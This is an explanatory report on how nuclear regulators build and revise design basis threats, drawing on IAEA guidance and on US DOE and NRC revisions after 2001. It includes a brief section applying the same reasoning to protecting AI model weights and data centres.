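# Keeping threat models current in security planning for high-consequence facilities

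## What is a threat model, and how does a security plan depend on it?

A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about who might attack a place, what those attackers want and what they can do. Security planners rely on one at high-consequence facilities, such as nuclear power stations and stores of weapons-usable uranium, where theft or sabotage could cause harm far beyond the site. No guard force can stop every conceivable attacker, so planners choose the attackers they will prepare for. The thickness of a door, the number of guards on a shift and the rules on who may enter a storeroom all follow from that choice.

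Nuclear security has a detailed public method for making a threat model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states protect nuclear sites and material, sets it out step by step in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide that replaced a 2009 edition and gave more room to cyber-attacks. The guidance does not bind states, but it builds on a principle in the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material that a state should base its physical protection on its "current evaluation of the threat". The word "current" makes this a continuing duty. Attackers acquire new tools and aims, while a plan that a regulator approved years ago remains formally valid.

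### From threat assessment to inspection

The work begins with a threat assessment, an evaluation of existing attackers and their abilities. Intelligence services, police, the armed forces, customs officers and the nuclear regulator pool what they know and discard reports they do not find credible. They then describe each potential adversary under about twenty headings, including motive, funding, weapons, planning skill, computer skill and help from inside the site. The IAEA advises against relying on a single source. It also asks analysts to consider credible abilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, because a security system designed only for known threats might not work against future ones.

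A government authority uses the assessment to write a threat statement, which describes the credible adversaries that sites need protection against. The statement can be a design basis threat (DBT) or a representative threat statement. A DBT lists attacker attributes, which operators use to design a facility's protection and regulators use to evaluate it. A representative threat statement describes attackers in less detail, and a regulator uses it to write fixed security requirements. The attributes in both, such as skills, tools, tactics and insider help, are called adversary characteristics.

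States protect their finished threat statements as sensitive information, so the public can study their form but not their full content. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has included design basis threats in its published regulations since 1979. The regulations describe the attackers only in general terms, and the specific attributes are in classified documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's January 2014 report *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

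A threat statement describes attackers but not a specific attack, so the operator works with the regulator to develop attack scenarios from it. For each scenario, the IAEA calls for a likely route, the time the attackers would need to get through each barrier, and the probability that sensors or monitoring would detect them. All of these estimates depend on the adversary characteristics. Suppose, with invented figures, that a door holds people with hand tools for ten minutes after the alarm sounds, and that guards arrive in eight. If the attackers bring power tools and need only five minutes, the guards arrive three minutes late, and the plan fails because the planners were wrong about the tools.

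The operator writes a security plan that sets out how the site's barriers, sensors, guards and procedures would counter the scenarios, and submits it to the regulator. In its 2018 guide to physical protection, the IAEA suggests making compliance with the approved plan a condition of the operating licence. A regulator that finds faults in the plan can withhold the licence, or grant it with a deadline for correcting them. Inspectors then visit, with and without notice, to check that the site follows its plan.

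Each step takes the previous one as given. An inspector who finds every camera working and every door locked has shown that the site matches the plan, but not that the plan suits the attackers the site may face. A force-on-force exercise tests more than an inspection does, because a mock attack team tries to reach its targets while the guards try to stop it. The IAEA recommends such comprehensive exercises at least every two to three years, and in 2005 the US Congress made them compulsory at nuclear power plants at least every three years. These exercises test whether the guards can beat the adversary described in the threat statement, so a site can pass and still be exposed if real attackers have abilities that the statement omits.

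### How a state builds a design basis threat

The IAEA lists five tasks for turning a threat assessment into a design basis threat (DBT): screen the adversaries, collate their characteristics, adjust these for policy, tailor them to the site, and finalise the statement.

Officials start screening by identifying the material and equipment whose theft or sabotage could have unacceptable radiological consequences. They then ask which adversaries in the assessment could bring that about. They may drop an adversary who lacks the ability, or one who has neither motive nor intention, though the IAEA urges caution about excluding a highly capable adversary when evidence about motive is limited. Officials should never drop an adversary because a site's existing defences would stop the attack. If the DBT leaves out an ability because a certain barrier already defeats it, the operator may later remove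 the barrier, since nothing in the DBT calls for it. The IAEA also wants officials to record why they excluded each adversary and to reopen the decision when new information undercuts the reason.

Collating means sorting the remaining adversaries into types and giving each type one set of characteristics. The characteristics define the type, and labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals" are only for reference. The IAEA asks for a combination of characteristics that could realistically occur together, and it rejects a composite attacker with the largest group, the best weapons and the deepest inside knowledge found anywhere in the assessment.

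Officials next adjust the result for policy, which can mean raising the assumed abilities out of prudence or lowering them because of cost. They then tailor it to the place, since remote and city-centre sites differ in access and local threats, and a road shipment needs entries for its route. Finally, the lead authority invites comments from other agencies and affected parties, decides the content and takes responsibility for it. Officials prepare a representative threat statement in the same way but with less rigour, and they skip the tailoring because the statement has to serve a whole class of sites.

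An appendix to the guide contains a 21-row model DBT with the answers left blank. The authority fills in each row twice, once for armed attackers and once for unarmed ones. The table below condenses the model.

| Group | Attribute | What the authority enters |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Theft; sabotage | Yes or no for each |
| Common | Number of attackers | A number |
| Common | Funding | Low or high |
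| Common | Insider support | Active or passive; violent or non-violent |
| Common | Tactics | Stealth, force or both |
| Common | Planning skills | For example diversions, simultaneous small groups, knowledge of the layout |
| Physical | Willingness to kill; willingness to die | Yes or no for each |
| Physical | Pathway | Air, road, rail, water or underground |
| Physical | Weapons; explosives | Types, and quantity of explosives (armed attackers only) |
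| Physical | Tools; technical skills | For example hand tools, power tools, ability to operate plant equipment |
| Physical | Contributing insider | For example guard, maintenance worker, material handler |
| Cyber | Software tools; hardware tools; expertise | For example standard or self-made software, knowledge of control systems |
| Cyber | Influence over the supply chain | Yes or no |
| Cyber | Persistence | Long-term or repeated attacks |
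| Cyber | Contributing insider | For example ordinary user, administrator, outside vendor |

Many of the entries are a single word or a choice between two, which makes the document easy to use. However, a change in the world can make such an entry wrong without any intermediate stage that would draw attention.

### Who gets to see the assumption

A regulator can pass the threat statement on to operators, or keep it and give them instructions instead. The choice affects how easily anyone notices that an entry is out of date.

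A performance-based requirement specifies a result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. The regulator gives the operator the DBT, and the operator designs a system to defeat it. The IAEA gives the example of a site where barriers delay attackers only briefly but a fast response makes up for it. The NRC takes this approach with power reactors and the most sensitive fuel plants. Each licensee develops its own defensive strategy and sets it out in plans that the commission reviews and approves. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation adopted an outcome-based framework in 2017. According to the Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, the framework requires operators to present claims, arguments and evidence that they meet the outcome it sets. The performance-based approach requires both regulator and operator to have security expertise, and the operator must be able to protect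 the threat information.

Under a prescriptive requirement, the regulator develops scenarios from a representative threat statement and uses its conclusions to list the measures the operator must take. The operator never sees the threat information. According to the IAEA, this approach is simpler for everyone, easier to inspect and better for secrecy, and it suits cases where both the threat and the possible consequences are low. Its weakness is that the operator must keep each measure working but does not have to ask whether the measures together are enough, because the state has already decided that.

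A state can combine these approaches. It may set performance-based requirements for its most dangerous material and prescriptive ones for the rest. It may also prescribe staff vetting and document protection and leave the rest of the design to the operator. Even when the rules are prescriptive, the IAEA wants them to be based on a DBT for Category I material, the kind most useful for a bomb (two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium is enough to qualify), and for sites where sabotage could have high radiological consequences.

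An IAEA provision on irradiated nuclear fuel shows how a rule can hide the assumption behind it. States may protect this fuel one category less strictly if its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at a distance of one metre. At that dose rate, a person who tried to handle the fuel would begin to suffer serious harm in less than an hour, and the original assumption was that this would deter thieves. In 2018 the IAEA warned that some contemporary adversaries had proved willing to risk death and might not be deterred, and it asked states to consider carefully whether the reduction was still acceptable. An inspector can apply the provision by measuring the dose rate, looking up the category and checking the protection for that category, without considering whether a thief would fear dying. The model DBT lists this assumption in a separate row, "willingness to die", so a reader who knows of recent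 suicide attacks can see at once that a "no" needs defending.

This advantage has limits. Only people with access to the DBT can spot a bad entry, and an operator who spots one may hesitate to report it, since protecting against a stronger assumed attacker usually costs more. A regulator that writes prescriptive rules still has the representative threat statement behind them, and if it records which threat characteristic led to each requirement, it can tell which rules to rewrite when the threat changes. The case for performance-based rules on this point rests on how the approaches work and on one documented example, not on a comparison of how quickly each kind of regulator has caught its mistakes.

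### One entry, from the table to the site

A single entry in a design basis threat (DBT) can shape a security plan. In an invented example, a research institute keeps a small store of radioactive material, and the authority's DBT for the store lists insider support as "passive" and the contributing insider as "maintenance". An insider is a person with authorised access who attacks or helps an attacker. The IAEA's *Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020) defines a passive insider as one who supplies information to another adversary, takes no other part and would probably stop if the chance of being identified were high.

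The institute's planners use this entry to write a scenario in which a technician who services the ventilation tells outsiders when the next delivery will arrive. To guard against this, the institute splits its delivery schedules, floor plans and security procedures into separately controlled parts and shows each employee only what the job requires, so the technician receives the ventilation drawings but never sees the schedule. The institute also logs who opened which document and when. The log should discourage a passive insider in particular, because the planners assume that such a person is afraid of being identified.

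Now suppose that the entry is wrong and the technician is an active insider, someone prepared to disable an alarm or open a door for others. The information controls still work as designed, and inspectors find the log complete, but these controls do not protect against a person whose job is to handle the equipment. Other measures in the same IAEA guide do. Authorised staff can test security equipment after every maintenance job, before it goes back into service. Under the two-person rule, two trained people work in sight of each other and of the material, and each knows enough to recognise an improper action by the other. The institute's plan contains neither measure because nothing in the DBT called for them. One wrong word in the DBT has left a gap at the site, even though the operator followed its plan and the inspectors did their job.

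Real plans have some protection against such errors. The IAEA recommends defence in depth, in which an insider has to overcome several independent layers, and a layer built for one attacker often hinders another. Overstating a threat also does less harm to security than understating it. If the authority had written "active" when the only real risk was a passive insider, the institute would have paid for unnecessary tests and a second person on each job, but the store would have remained safe. Overstating the threat in every row, though, would use up money that the site needs elsewhere. Even when an entry is correct, the measure it leads to rests on assumptions of its own. The IAEA warns that the two-person rule weakens when partners grow complacent through long friendship, and it advises managers to rotate them.

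### Model weights and AI data centres

The same reasoning can apply to sites that hold no nuclear material, including those of companies that develop advanced AI. The relevant assets here are model weights and AI data centres. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. AI data centres are buildings that house the specialised chips used to train and run those models, along with power and cooling equipment.

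An attacker may want to damage a data centre, just as one may want to damage a nuclear plant. The owner can see the damage and repair the building or replace the chips. The theft of model weights has no close nuclear equivalent. When someone steals plutonium, the owner has less of it, so a careful inventory can reveal the loss. One of the IAEA's four objectives for physical protection is to locate and recover missing material. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Even if police seize the thief's copy, they cannot establish that it was the only one, because further copies cost almost nothing to make.

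A thief may still lack the computers to run the model, an interrupted transfer may yield an unusable fragment, and a newer model may reduce the value of the old one. These limit the damage but do not restore the owner's sole control. Weights also change which rows of a threat statement deserve the most attention. The IAEA judges that a cyber-attack alone is very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material, since someone still has to carry the material away. A cyber-attack can be enough to steal weights, because they are data, so the entries on computer expertise, persistence, suppliers and insiders with administrator access become central. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of weights in Security Levels, according to the attackers it should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states.

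The difference also makes an outdated threat model more damaging for an AI developer. Police can search for material stolen from a nuclear store while the authorities correct their assumptions, but a developer that corrects its assumptions after a theft of weights protects only the models that nobody has yet copied.

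## Why do adversary assumptions go out of date, and how long does correction take?

An entry in a threat statement that was right when officials signed it can be wrong a few years later. The fullest public record of how this happens and how long correction takes comes from the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the NRC and the Department of Energy (DOE) had to rewrite their design basis threats (DBTs) at the same time. DOE owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, which contractors run and guard. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined DOE's work repeatedly over the following decade.

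### How an assumption goes out of date

Adversary assumptions go out of date because attackers acquire new means and aims. The US Department of Energy's design basis threat on 11 September 2001 dated from 1999 and drew on a 1998 intelligence assessment. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004), the attacks suggested larger groups, larger vehicle bombs and a stronger wish to cause mass casualties than the department had assumed. In April 1998, its security office had stated that scattering radioactive material by sabotage would not appeal to terrorists if a site met baseline requirements. Five years later, the department told sites for the first time to plan specific protection against such sabotage for places like waste stores and science laboratories.

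The same asset can become more valuable to attackers when their goals change. Someone who wants to sell plutonium has to get it off the site, but someone who wants mass casualties and expects to die might try to cause a nuclear detonation there, which the department calls an improvised nuclear device. A site that planned to stop thieves on their way out then has to keep attackers from reaching the material at all.

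The site itself can change, or turn out to differ from its description. In 2005 the department emptied the one building at its Idaho laboratory known to store Category I material. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005), a visiting team then suggested that several other buildings might contain unrecognised Category I material. Elsewhere, inspectors found a weapons site preparing to start operations with nuclear material in 2003 under security plans that did not meet even the 1999 DBT, and the site postponed the work.

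Planners also copy assumptions into documents that nobody thinks of as part of the threat model. When the department decided to retrain its guards as an "elite force", it found it would have to change its policy manuals, the federal fitness regulations, its guard contracts and its union agreements. Someone who reads in the regulations that guards must run half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds has no reason to ask what kind of attacker the standard was meant for.

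Secrecy keeps out people who might object. The department controlled knowledge about improvised nuclear devices so tightly that some of its own sites had no information on whether their material posed that risk. It also refused to let GAO see the draft DBTs between May 2002 and May 2003, when an outside objection could most easily have changed the text. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since anyone who read the DBT would learn what size of attack a site is not required to be able to defeat. Changes in attackers, assets and sites make an assumption wrong, and copying and secrecy then help to keep it in use.

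### Measuring the delay

Revision delay is the time between a change in the threat and working protection against it. It has three parts:

revision delay = time to recognise + time to revise + time to implement

Correction has three stages: recognition, revision and implementation. Recognition ends when the responsible officials accept that the assumption is wrong. Revision ends when the authority issues a new threat statement or an equivalent requirement, and implementation ends when the sites can defeat the new attacker. In a hypothetical case, officials take one year to accept that an assumption is wrong and two to rewrite the design basis threat, and the sites take three to adapt. Correction then takes six years, and halving the drafting time would shorten it by only one year.

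Counting from 11 September 2001, the obvious starting date for the American cases, makes the agencies look faster than they were, because the hijackers had formed their aims and trained for them before that day. By that count, the department's officials recognised almost immediately that the 1999 design basis threat was obsolete, so almost all of the measured delay was time spent revising it and implementing the changes.

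### Twenty months to a new design basis threat

The department increased security at its sites while it revised the DBT. Within hours of the attacks, it raised their alert level and required nearly 30 extra measures, including more vehicle inspections and more guards with heavier arms. These cost each site between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime. Exhausted guards trained less and took part in fewer force-on-force exercises, and most sites did not test whether the measures would work against a larger attacking group. The sites were still officially required to defeat only the attackers described in the 1999 DBT.

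The deputy energy secretary signed the new design basis threat (DBT) on 20 May 2003, just over 20 months after the September 2001 attacks (GAO counts 21). Part of the delay began outside the department, which traditionally bases its DBT on the Postulated Threat, a classified assessment, led by the Defense Intelligence Agency, of possible attacks on nuclear weapons sites. The intelligence agencies planned to finish a new edition by April 2002 but released it in January 2003. Officials blamed other work created by the attacks, and sharp disputes about how capable future terrorists would be and how much it would cost to defend against them. The energy and defence departments had begun a joint interim statement in December 2001, but abandoned it because neither wanted to act without the assessment.

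Meanwhile the department sent four drafts through its ordinary policy procedure, which typically allows 60 days for comments and another 60 for settling disagreements, and aims for consensus among headquarters, field offices and contractors. Officials disagreed there too about the size of the threat and the money needed to meet it. Some called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford. The department's own analysis had concluded that budgetary and political pressure appeared to have influenced the number of attackers assumed in earlier design basis threats.

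The department's director of security policy told GAO that his office had worked as fast as the late assessment and the policy procedure allowed. GAO considered the search for consensus a key factor in the delay, because the department had been working on the design basis threat (DBT) for most of the period. The wait for the assessment did matter, since only the fourth draft, of April 2003, took account of the finished version, and the deputy secretary signed the DBT about four months after the assessment's release. But the department then set the threat for most of its sites below the level in the assessment, which makes it harder to argue that it could not have acted without one.

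The lower threat came from a graded approach. The department judged complete nuclear weapons to be the most attractive target and required sites that held them to prepare for a larger group than sites with only plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Its security office gave GAO three defenses of this approach. First, it believed that the Postulated Threat covered only completed weapons and test devices, but GAO found no such distinction in the assessment. Second, it argued that the assessment described the worst case worldwide over ten years, whereas a DBT covered the next five years at sites inside the United States, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. GAO replied that the 1998 assessment had separated domestic from foreign threats, and that the intelligence agencies had dropped the separation after the attacks. Third, the office called the assessment a reference guide, not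 a policy. The assessment does leave security decisions to policymakers, though in 1999 the department had adopted its exact figure for the size of the attacking group.

The department's own oversight office also objected, arguing that sites where attackers might improvise a nuclear device should meet the same standard as sites with finished weapons, because the worst outcome at both was a nuclear detonation. The new DBT also required sites to protect against chemical sabotage to "industry standards", but GAO pointed out that no such standards existed. The department had replaced an obsolete document with one that already needed revision in parts.

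### Why the 2006 deadline was unrealistic

The department gave its sites until 30 September 2006, the end of fiscal year 2006, to meet the new DBT, which would have made the whole delay about 61 months. Most sites told GAO they would need two to five years, if they received enough money, so full compliance might come as late as fiscal year 2008.

Much of the work had to happen in sequence. A site could not budget for improvements until it had assessed where the new attackers would beat its defences. For that it needed a classified list of the attackers' capabilities, which the department issued in February 2004, and detailed guidance, which the department had promised for October 2003 and delivered at the end of January 2004. Officials expected a new formula for calculating risk to take at least another year to reach full use. The 2003 and 2004 budgets contained nothing for the new DBT, and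 officials thought the 2005 estimates were poor because most sites had not finished their assessments. GAO concluded that the first budget to come close to the real cost might be the one for 2006, the year the work was supposed to end.

Some of the necessary work was outside the security budget. One site had to close and empty two facilities, consolidate the remaining material in others, and ship the most sensitive material elsewhere. The shipping depended on a different office with its own budget. The department had no plan that covered all of this work.

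The memorandum that accompanied the DBT caused further trouble because it described the DBT as effective immediately but said that sites would implement much of it in fiscal years 2005 and 2006. Many sites took this to mean that inspectors should hold them to the 1999 DBT until then. In September 2003 the deputy secretary clarified that new and restarted operations had to comply immediately.

GAO warned that some sites would be at higher risk under the new design basis threat (DBT) than under the old one, even though their defences had not weakened. The department rated risk by comparing a site's defences with the assumed attackers, and the attackers in the new DBT were stronger.

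### Revisions that overtook the work

GAO's criticism, pressure from Congress and a new intelligence review led the department to issue a more demanding DBT in October 2004, with a deadline of October 2008. The department had also changed its procedure. According to GAO's follow-up notes on its recommendations, the department judged its policy process ill-suited to conditions after 11 September, and the deputy secretary issued later DBTs as directives. The department was already re-examining the DBT in April 2004, so this revision took about six months. The new procedure probably explains only part of that speed, since the drafters could start from a recent DBT and a finished assessment.

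Faster drafting did not help the sites with their own work. For its 2005 report, GAO interviewed 105 guards at five sites that the department ran for energy research and environmental clean-up. Sixty-five rated their force's readiness as high, but 74 said they were not at all confident that they could defeat the attackers in the 2004 DBT. GAO chose the guards at random and cautioned that their answers could not be generalized to the whole force. Still, many of them evidently felt ready for the job they knew but not for the one described in the new DBT.

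The department's remedies needed more time than the deadline allowed. Officials estimated that creating the elite force would take about five years, until fiscal year 2010. They also planned to move nuclear material into fewer places. At the Savannah River Site, in South Carolina, gathering the material in one area would free more than 100 guards and could save over $100 million. But the Hanford Site, in Washington state, postponed its shipments to Savannah River in February 2005, partly because Savannah River could not store some of the material in its existing form. Hanford then faced costs of about $85 million a year to protect material it had expected to send away. GAO (2007) found that the consolidation plans still lacked information needed to keep them on schedule and within cost.

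On 29 November 2005 the Department of Energy replaced the DBT again. In June 2007 the department's inspector general described this version as a further increase in requirements and reported that weapons sites were still adapting to it. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group in Washington, wrote that the energy secretary had lowered the requirements to save money. Both accounts can be true, because the inspector general was comparing the new version with the 2003 one, and POGO was comparing it with the 2004 one.

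By then, Congress had allowed only the secretary or the deputy secretary to approve a delay beyond the 2008 deadline. According to *World and Nation* (2007) in The Tech, a student newspaper at MIT, the department told Congress in 2006 that six sites would be ready in time, but GAO expected one of them, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to miss the date. That would leave five sites, consistent with POGO's report that fewer than half of eleven sites would be ready.

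The Department of Energy's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008) replaced the 2005 design basis threat (DBT) on 12 August 2008. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) describes the policy as conceptually identical to a DBT, but says it generally assumed a smaller and less capable adversary than the 2005 version and set no deadline. Only one site had implemented the 2005 DBT, and most of the others stopped trying. They had to keep meeting the May 2003 DBT while they studied the new policy. POGO's *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) counts the policy as the fourth new requirement in six years.

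The full delay can therefore be measured only for the 2003 DBT. In 2007 the department told Congress that all its sites could meet it. That was 64 to 76 months after the attacks, depending on the month, though some sites may have been ready earlier. GAO checked the claim and found that the sites had approved plans and that nearly all had been inspected, with the guards mostly performing well. One site was rated "needs improvement" in 2008.

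The intervals between versions help explain why the later ones fared worse. The department replaced its DBT after about 17 months, then after 13, then after 32, while most sites had estimated that they needed 24 to 60 months to carry out a single version. If an authority revises its DBT faster than sites can build, they will always be working towards an old version. A barrier built for one version usually helps with the next, but a site that expects another change soon has a reason to wait.

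The events of 2008 also show that a delay can end without any new protection if the authority lowers the assumed threat to a level the sites can already meet. The reasons for that decision are classified. Officials may have had better intelligence by then, or they may have wanted to limit spending. Cost is a plausible motive, though that does not prove the lower figure was wrong. Spending on guards and physical security across the department had risen by almost 60 per cent in real terms since 2001, to $862 million, and there had been talk of a "funding basis threat" five years earlier.

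### Orders first, a rule later

The NRC took a different legal route, issuing orders first and changing its regulations later. After 11 September it reviewed security at its licensees, consulted government agencies and the industry, and studied intelligence on potential attackers. On 29 April 2003, just under 20 months after the attacks, it ordered power reactors and the most sensitive fuel plants to defend against a stronger DBT. The licensees had to rewrite their security plans, add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles further from the buildings and screen staff more thoroughly. The commission had approved the new plans by 29 October 2004, about 38 months after the attacks. It did not add the general requirements to its regulations until 19 March 2007, about 66 months after the attacks.

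Because a rule binds a whole class of licensees, the commission has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and answer them. An order binds only the licensees that receive it, and the commission could settle its contents with a limited group of agencies and companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the commission published the proposed rule on 7 November 2005 and allowed 75 days for comments, then added 30 because an industry group pointed out that the period included the year-end holidays. It received 919 comments. Congress had also directed it, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks and help from several employees at once.

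Public consultation accounts for only part of the difference. About 47 months passed between the orders and the final rule, some 30 of them before the commission published a proposal. The commission wanted experience with the orders first, and the plants were already working under them. During that time, a citizens' group petitioned for a stronger design basis threat (DBT), including protection against aircraft, and Congress required the new rule.

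For existing plants, then, 38 months, not 66, is the better estimate of the gap in protection. The slower route did allow the commission to add coordinated groups of attackers, attacks by water and a cyber threat to the public text, and to delete a phrase that had limited the attackers' land vehicles to those with four-wheel drive. It also let members of the public challenge the commission's reasoning, although the size of the assumed force, which several of them criticised, remained secret.

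The commission also made later revisions easier. After its periodic threat reviews, it can update the restricted documents behind the rule without issuing a new rule, as long as the changes stay within the published text. But outsiders cannot see what has changed, and people who disagree lose the opportunity a public rule gives them to object.

| Date | Agency and step | Months since 11 September 2001 |
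|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2003 | NRC orders a strengthened DBT | 20 |
| 20 May 2003 | DOE issues its new DBT | 20 |
| October 2004 | DOE issues a more demanding DBT | 37 |
| 29 October 2004 | NRC has approved its licensees' new plans | 38 |
| 29 November 2005 | DOE revises the DBT again | 51 |
| 30 September 2006 | DOE's original deadline for the 2003 DBT | 61 |
| 19 March 2007 | NRC publishes its final rule | 66 |
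| During 2007 | DOE reports that all sites can meet the 2003 DBT | 64 to 76 |
| 12 August 2008 | DOE adopts a policy with a generally smaller adversary | 83 |

The two agencies issued their first new requirements three weeks apart, although one used a fast legal instrument and the other a slow consensus procedure. The dates may be close because the agencies coordinated and relied on intelligence about the same attackers. If so, the timing of the first revision depended less on the choice of instrument than on how long officials took to agree on who the attackers were.

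The larger difference was in implementation. NRC licensees had approved plans 18 months after the orders, while the department could not report all its sites ready until at least 43 months after its DBT. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the department, because an approved plan is weaker evidence of readiness than a defence that has performed well in an inspection, and some of the department's sites had to close buildings and move plutonium.

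### Sudden shocks and slow drift

Both cases follow the same attack in the same country, and the agencies consulted each other, so the two measurements are not fully independent. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because everyone learned on the same morning that the old assumptions were wrong, Congress was paying attention, and security funding was growing. Even so, revising the assumptions took 20 months, and putting working protection in place took at least three years and, in some places, more than five.

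When a threat changes slowly, officials have no clear date for revising their assumptions. The IAEA allows states to protect irradiated fuel less strictly on the assumption that thieves fear death. In 2018, about seventeen years after the September 11 hijackers showed that some attackers do not, the agency was still asking states to reconsider that assumption. Some states may have tightened their own rules long before, but no single event forced the others to. The same is true of any tool that spreads gradually, as small drones have.

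Revision and implementation could go faster after a gradual change than they did after 2001. The shock of 2001 slowed the response because it overloaded the intelligence agencies, wore out the guards and forced every site to compete for money at once. A gradual change might fit into regular reviews and ordinary budgets, and a site could adapt when it next replaced its equipment. But neither revision nor implementation can start until someone recognises the change, and the American cases contain no evidence on how long that takes without an attack.

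The time sites take to meet a new threat statement suggests how far ahead the statement needs to cover. The Department of Energy's security office said that its design basis threat (DBT) covered the threat over the next five years. By the time the department could report that every site met the 2003 DBT, most of those five years had passed.

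## How do regulators review and revise a threat model?

Sites can take several years to meet a new design basis threat (DBT), so the authority that wrote the DBT has to keep checking it while they build. The IAEA has published a procedure for this. The NRC and the British government both review their threat statements every year and can act between reviews, but they differ in how they turn a review into a revision.

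### The IAEA's procedure

A review begins with the threat assessment, because officials derive the DBT from it. The IAEA asks states to check periodically whether the assessment still gives a comprehensive and balanced view of the credible threats. It gives 12 to 18 months as an example interval but leaves the choice to each state. The review follows the same process as the original assessment, so the intelligence services, police and other agencies must pool their information again. They can also consider threats with no known link to nuclear security. For example, if thieves had used a new cutting tool only on cash depots, the reviewers could ask whether it would also work on a nuclear store.

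Some events call for a review before the next scheduled date. The IAEA lists four kinds of review trigger:

- An event or act, in the state or elsewhere, significantly changes the threat to nuclear security or how officials perceive it. It need not involve nuclear material.
- A significant change in policy, law or international arrangements alters the responsibilities of the authorities or the operator, for example for armed response.
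- A change at a site alters the possible consequences of an attack. Examples include a different type of facility or more highly enriched uranium, but also changes that reduce the danger, such as a switch to lower-category material.
- A government authority, a technical support organisation or an operator proposes a review.

The last trigger gives an operator a formal way to question an entry in the DBT, though the likely cost may discourage it.

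A review does not have to end in a revision. If the threat assessment no longer covers all credible threats adequately, the IAEA wants the state to revise it with every relevant organisation taking part. The state then has to revise the DBT only if the changes to the assessment are "substantial and fundamental", though officials may also reopen it because of new policy, experience with security systems or an actual security event. This higher threshold spares sites the kind of rapid changes that Department of Energy sites went through between 2003 and 2008.

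The threshold can also let small changes add up unnoticed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a door holds attackers for ten minutes and guards arrive in eight. Each year reviewers find that better tools have cut the delay by half a minute, and reasonably decide that this is not a fundamental change. After five reviews the door holds for seven and a half minutes, and the guards arrive too late. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing each new assessment with the one the DBT is based on, rather than with last year's.

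### When there is no time for a review

Officials may learn or suspect that attackers have an unexpected ability that calls for immediate action. The IAEA advises states to set up a process in advance for sharing threat information among authorities and with operators. An operator that hears of a change in the threat through informal channels should also tell the regulator, so that the authorities can judge whether the information is credible and how urgently to respond.

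A state can also define elevated threat levels in advance and attach extra security measures to each. When it declares a level, operators put those measures in place without having to design or negotiate them during the emergency. Britain has a similar arrangement. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to prepare measures that they can step up quickly as the threat rises, according to ONR's guide for inspectors, *The Threat* (2022). The government makes most changes of level, but in exceptional cases a site may raise its own response level on credible advice from a verified source, or because local circumstances warrant it.

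Preset measures can be a poor match for a new ability because officials chose them before they knew what it would be. Extra guards and vehicle searches help against many kinds of attacker but may do little against someone who enters through a supplier's software. They are also hard to sustain, and after September 2001 they exhausted the Department of Energy's guards. Such measures can give the authorities time to revise the DBT, but they leave the old one in force.

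### What the NRC can change without a new rule

The NRC divides its threat model among several documents with different legal force. The highest is 10 CFR 73.1, a public section of the federal regulations that describes the attackers in general terms. Only rulemaking, which includes a round of public comments, can change it. The NRC can act faster by issuing an order to particular licensees, as it did in April 2003.

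The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts details of the threat, such as specific weapons, in adversary characteristics documents. These contain classified material or Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive security information that the NRC shares only with people who need it. Regulatory guides describe methods that NRC staff will accept for meeting the rules. The NRC can revise both kinds of document without rulemaking, as long as it stays within the regulation's text.

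The wording of the public rule therefore determines how much the commission can later revise out of public view. In the 2007 rule, the commission changed "up to and including" to "including" in the passage on attackers' weapons, explaining that it wanted flexibility in defining their range. The old phrase could be read as an upper limit, so removing it lets the commission cover more weapons in the protected documents before it needs a new rule.

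Some members of the public objected to this arrangement and wanted the protected documents incorporated into the rule by reference. The draft reply in NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) rejected the idea because incorporation might lead to the documents' disclosure. It also stated that only the text of the rule is legally binding and that the protected documents are guidance. The staff had shared drafts of them with licensees and an industry group, reasoning that licensees needed them to design their defences. The commission said that it could not legally consider economic factors when deciding what level of protection is adequate, but could weigh the relative costs of different ways to meet a requirement when writing the detailed guidance.

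A regulator can make updated adversary characteristics binding by issuing an order. The NRC issued one in March 2006, while it was still working on the public rule.

The guides can change without rulemaking, but revising them has sometimes been slow. In December 2015, the staff sent cleared readers a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.69, which explains how to apply the DBT for sabotage. Comments closed in March 2016, and the staff submitted a paper on the matter to the commissioners in 2018. The commissioners issued their decision in November 2021, and the final text followed on 3 March 2022, about 74 months after the draft went out, according to NRC's *Guidance for the Application of Radiological Sabotage Design-Basis Threat* (2022). By comparison, the 2007 DBT rule took 16 months from proposal to publication.

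This delay did not necessarily leave plants less well protected. The revision updated the guide's adversary characteristics to match security requirements that the NRC had already changed since 2007, and it clarified points raised in inspections and force-on-force exercises. Licensees do not have to follow the guide, and the staff said they did not intend to use it to force changes on existing plants. Still, anyone who relied on the guide between 2007 and 2022 had an older description of the attackers than the one in the requirements.

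A public guide also lagged, so secrecy is not the only possible cause of such delays. On the same day in 2022, the NRC invited comments on a new version of its cyber-security guide for nuclear plants. Among other things, the draft added guidance on equipment outside the reactor systems. In 2010, the commission had clarified that equipment's place in the cyber-security rule.

### The annual review and the advisories

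The NRC has carried out threat reviews since 1979. Its web page *Threat Assessment*, last updated in March 2020, describes the current process. One branch follows intelligence on terrorist tactics, insiders and nuclear smuggling, and works with the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. Every 12 months it sends the commissioners its conclusions in an Annual Threat Environment Review, which is meant to ensure that the DBTs remain a valid basis for designing security. If significant information calls a DBT into question between reviews, the staff must notify the commissioners immediately.

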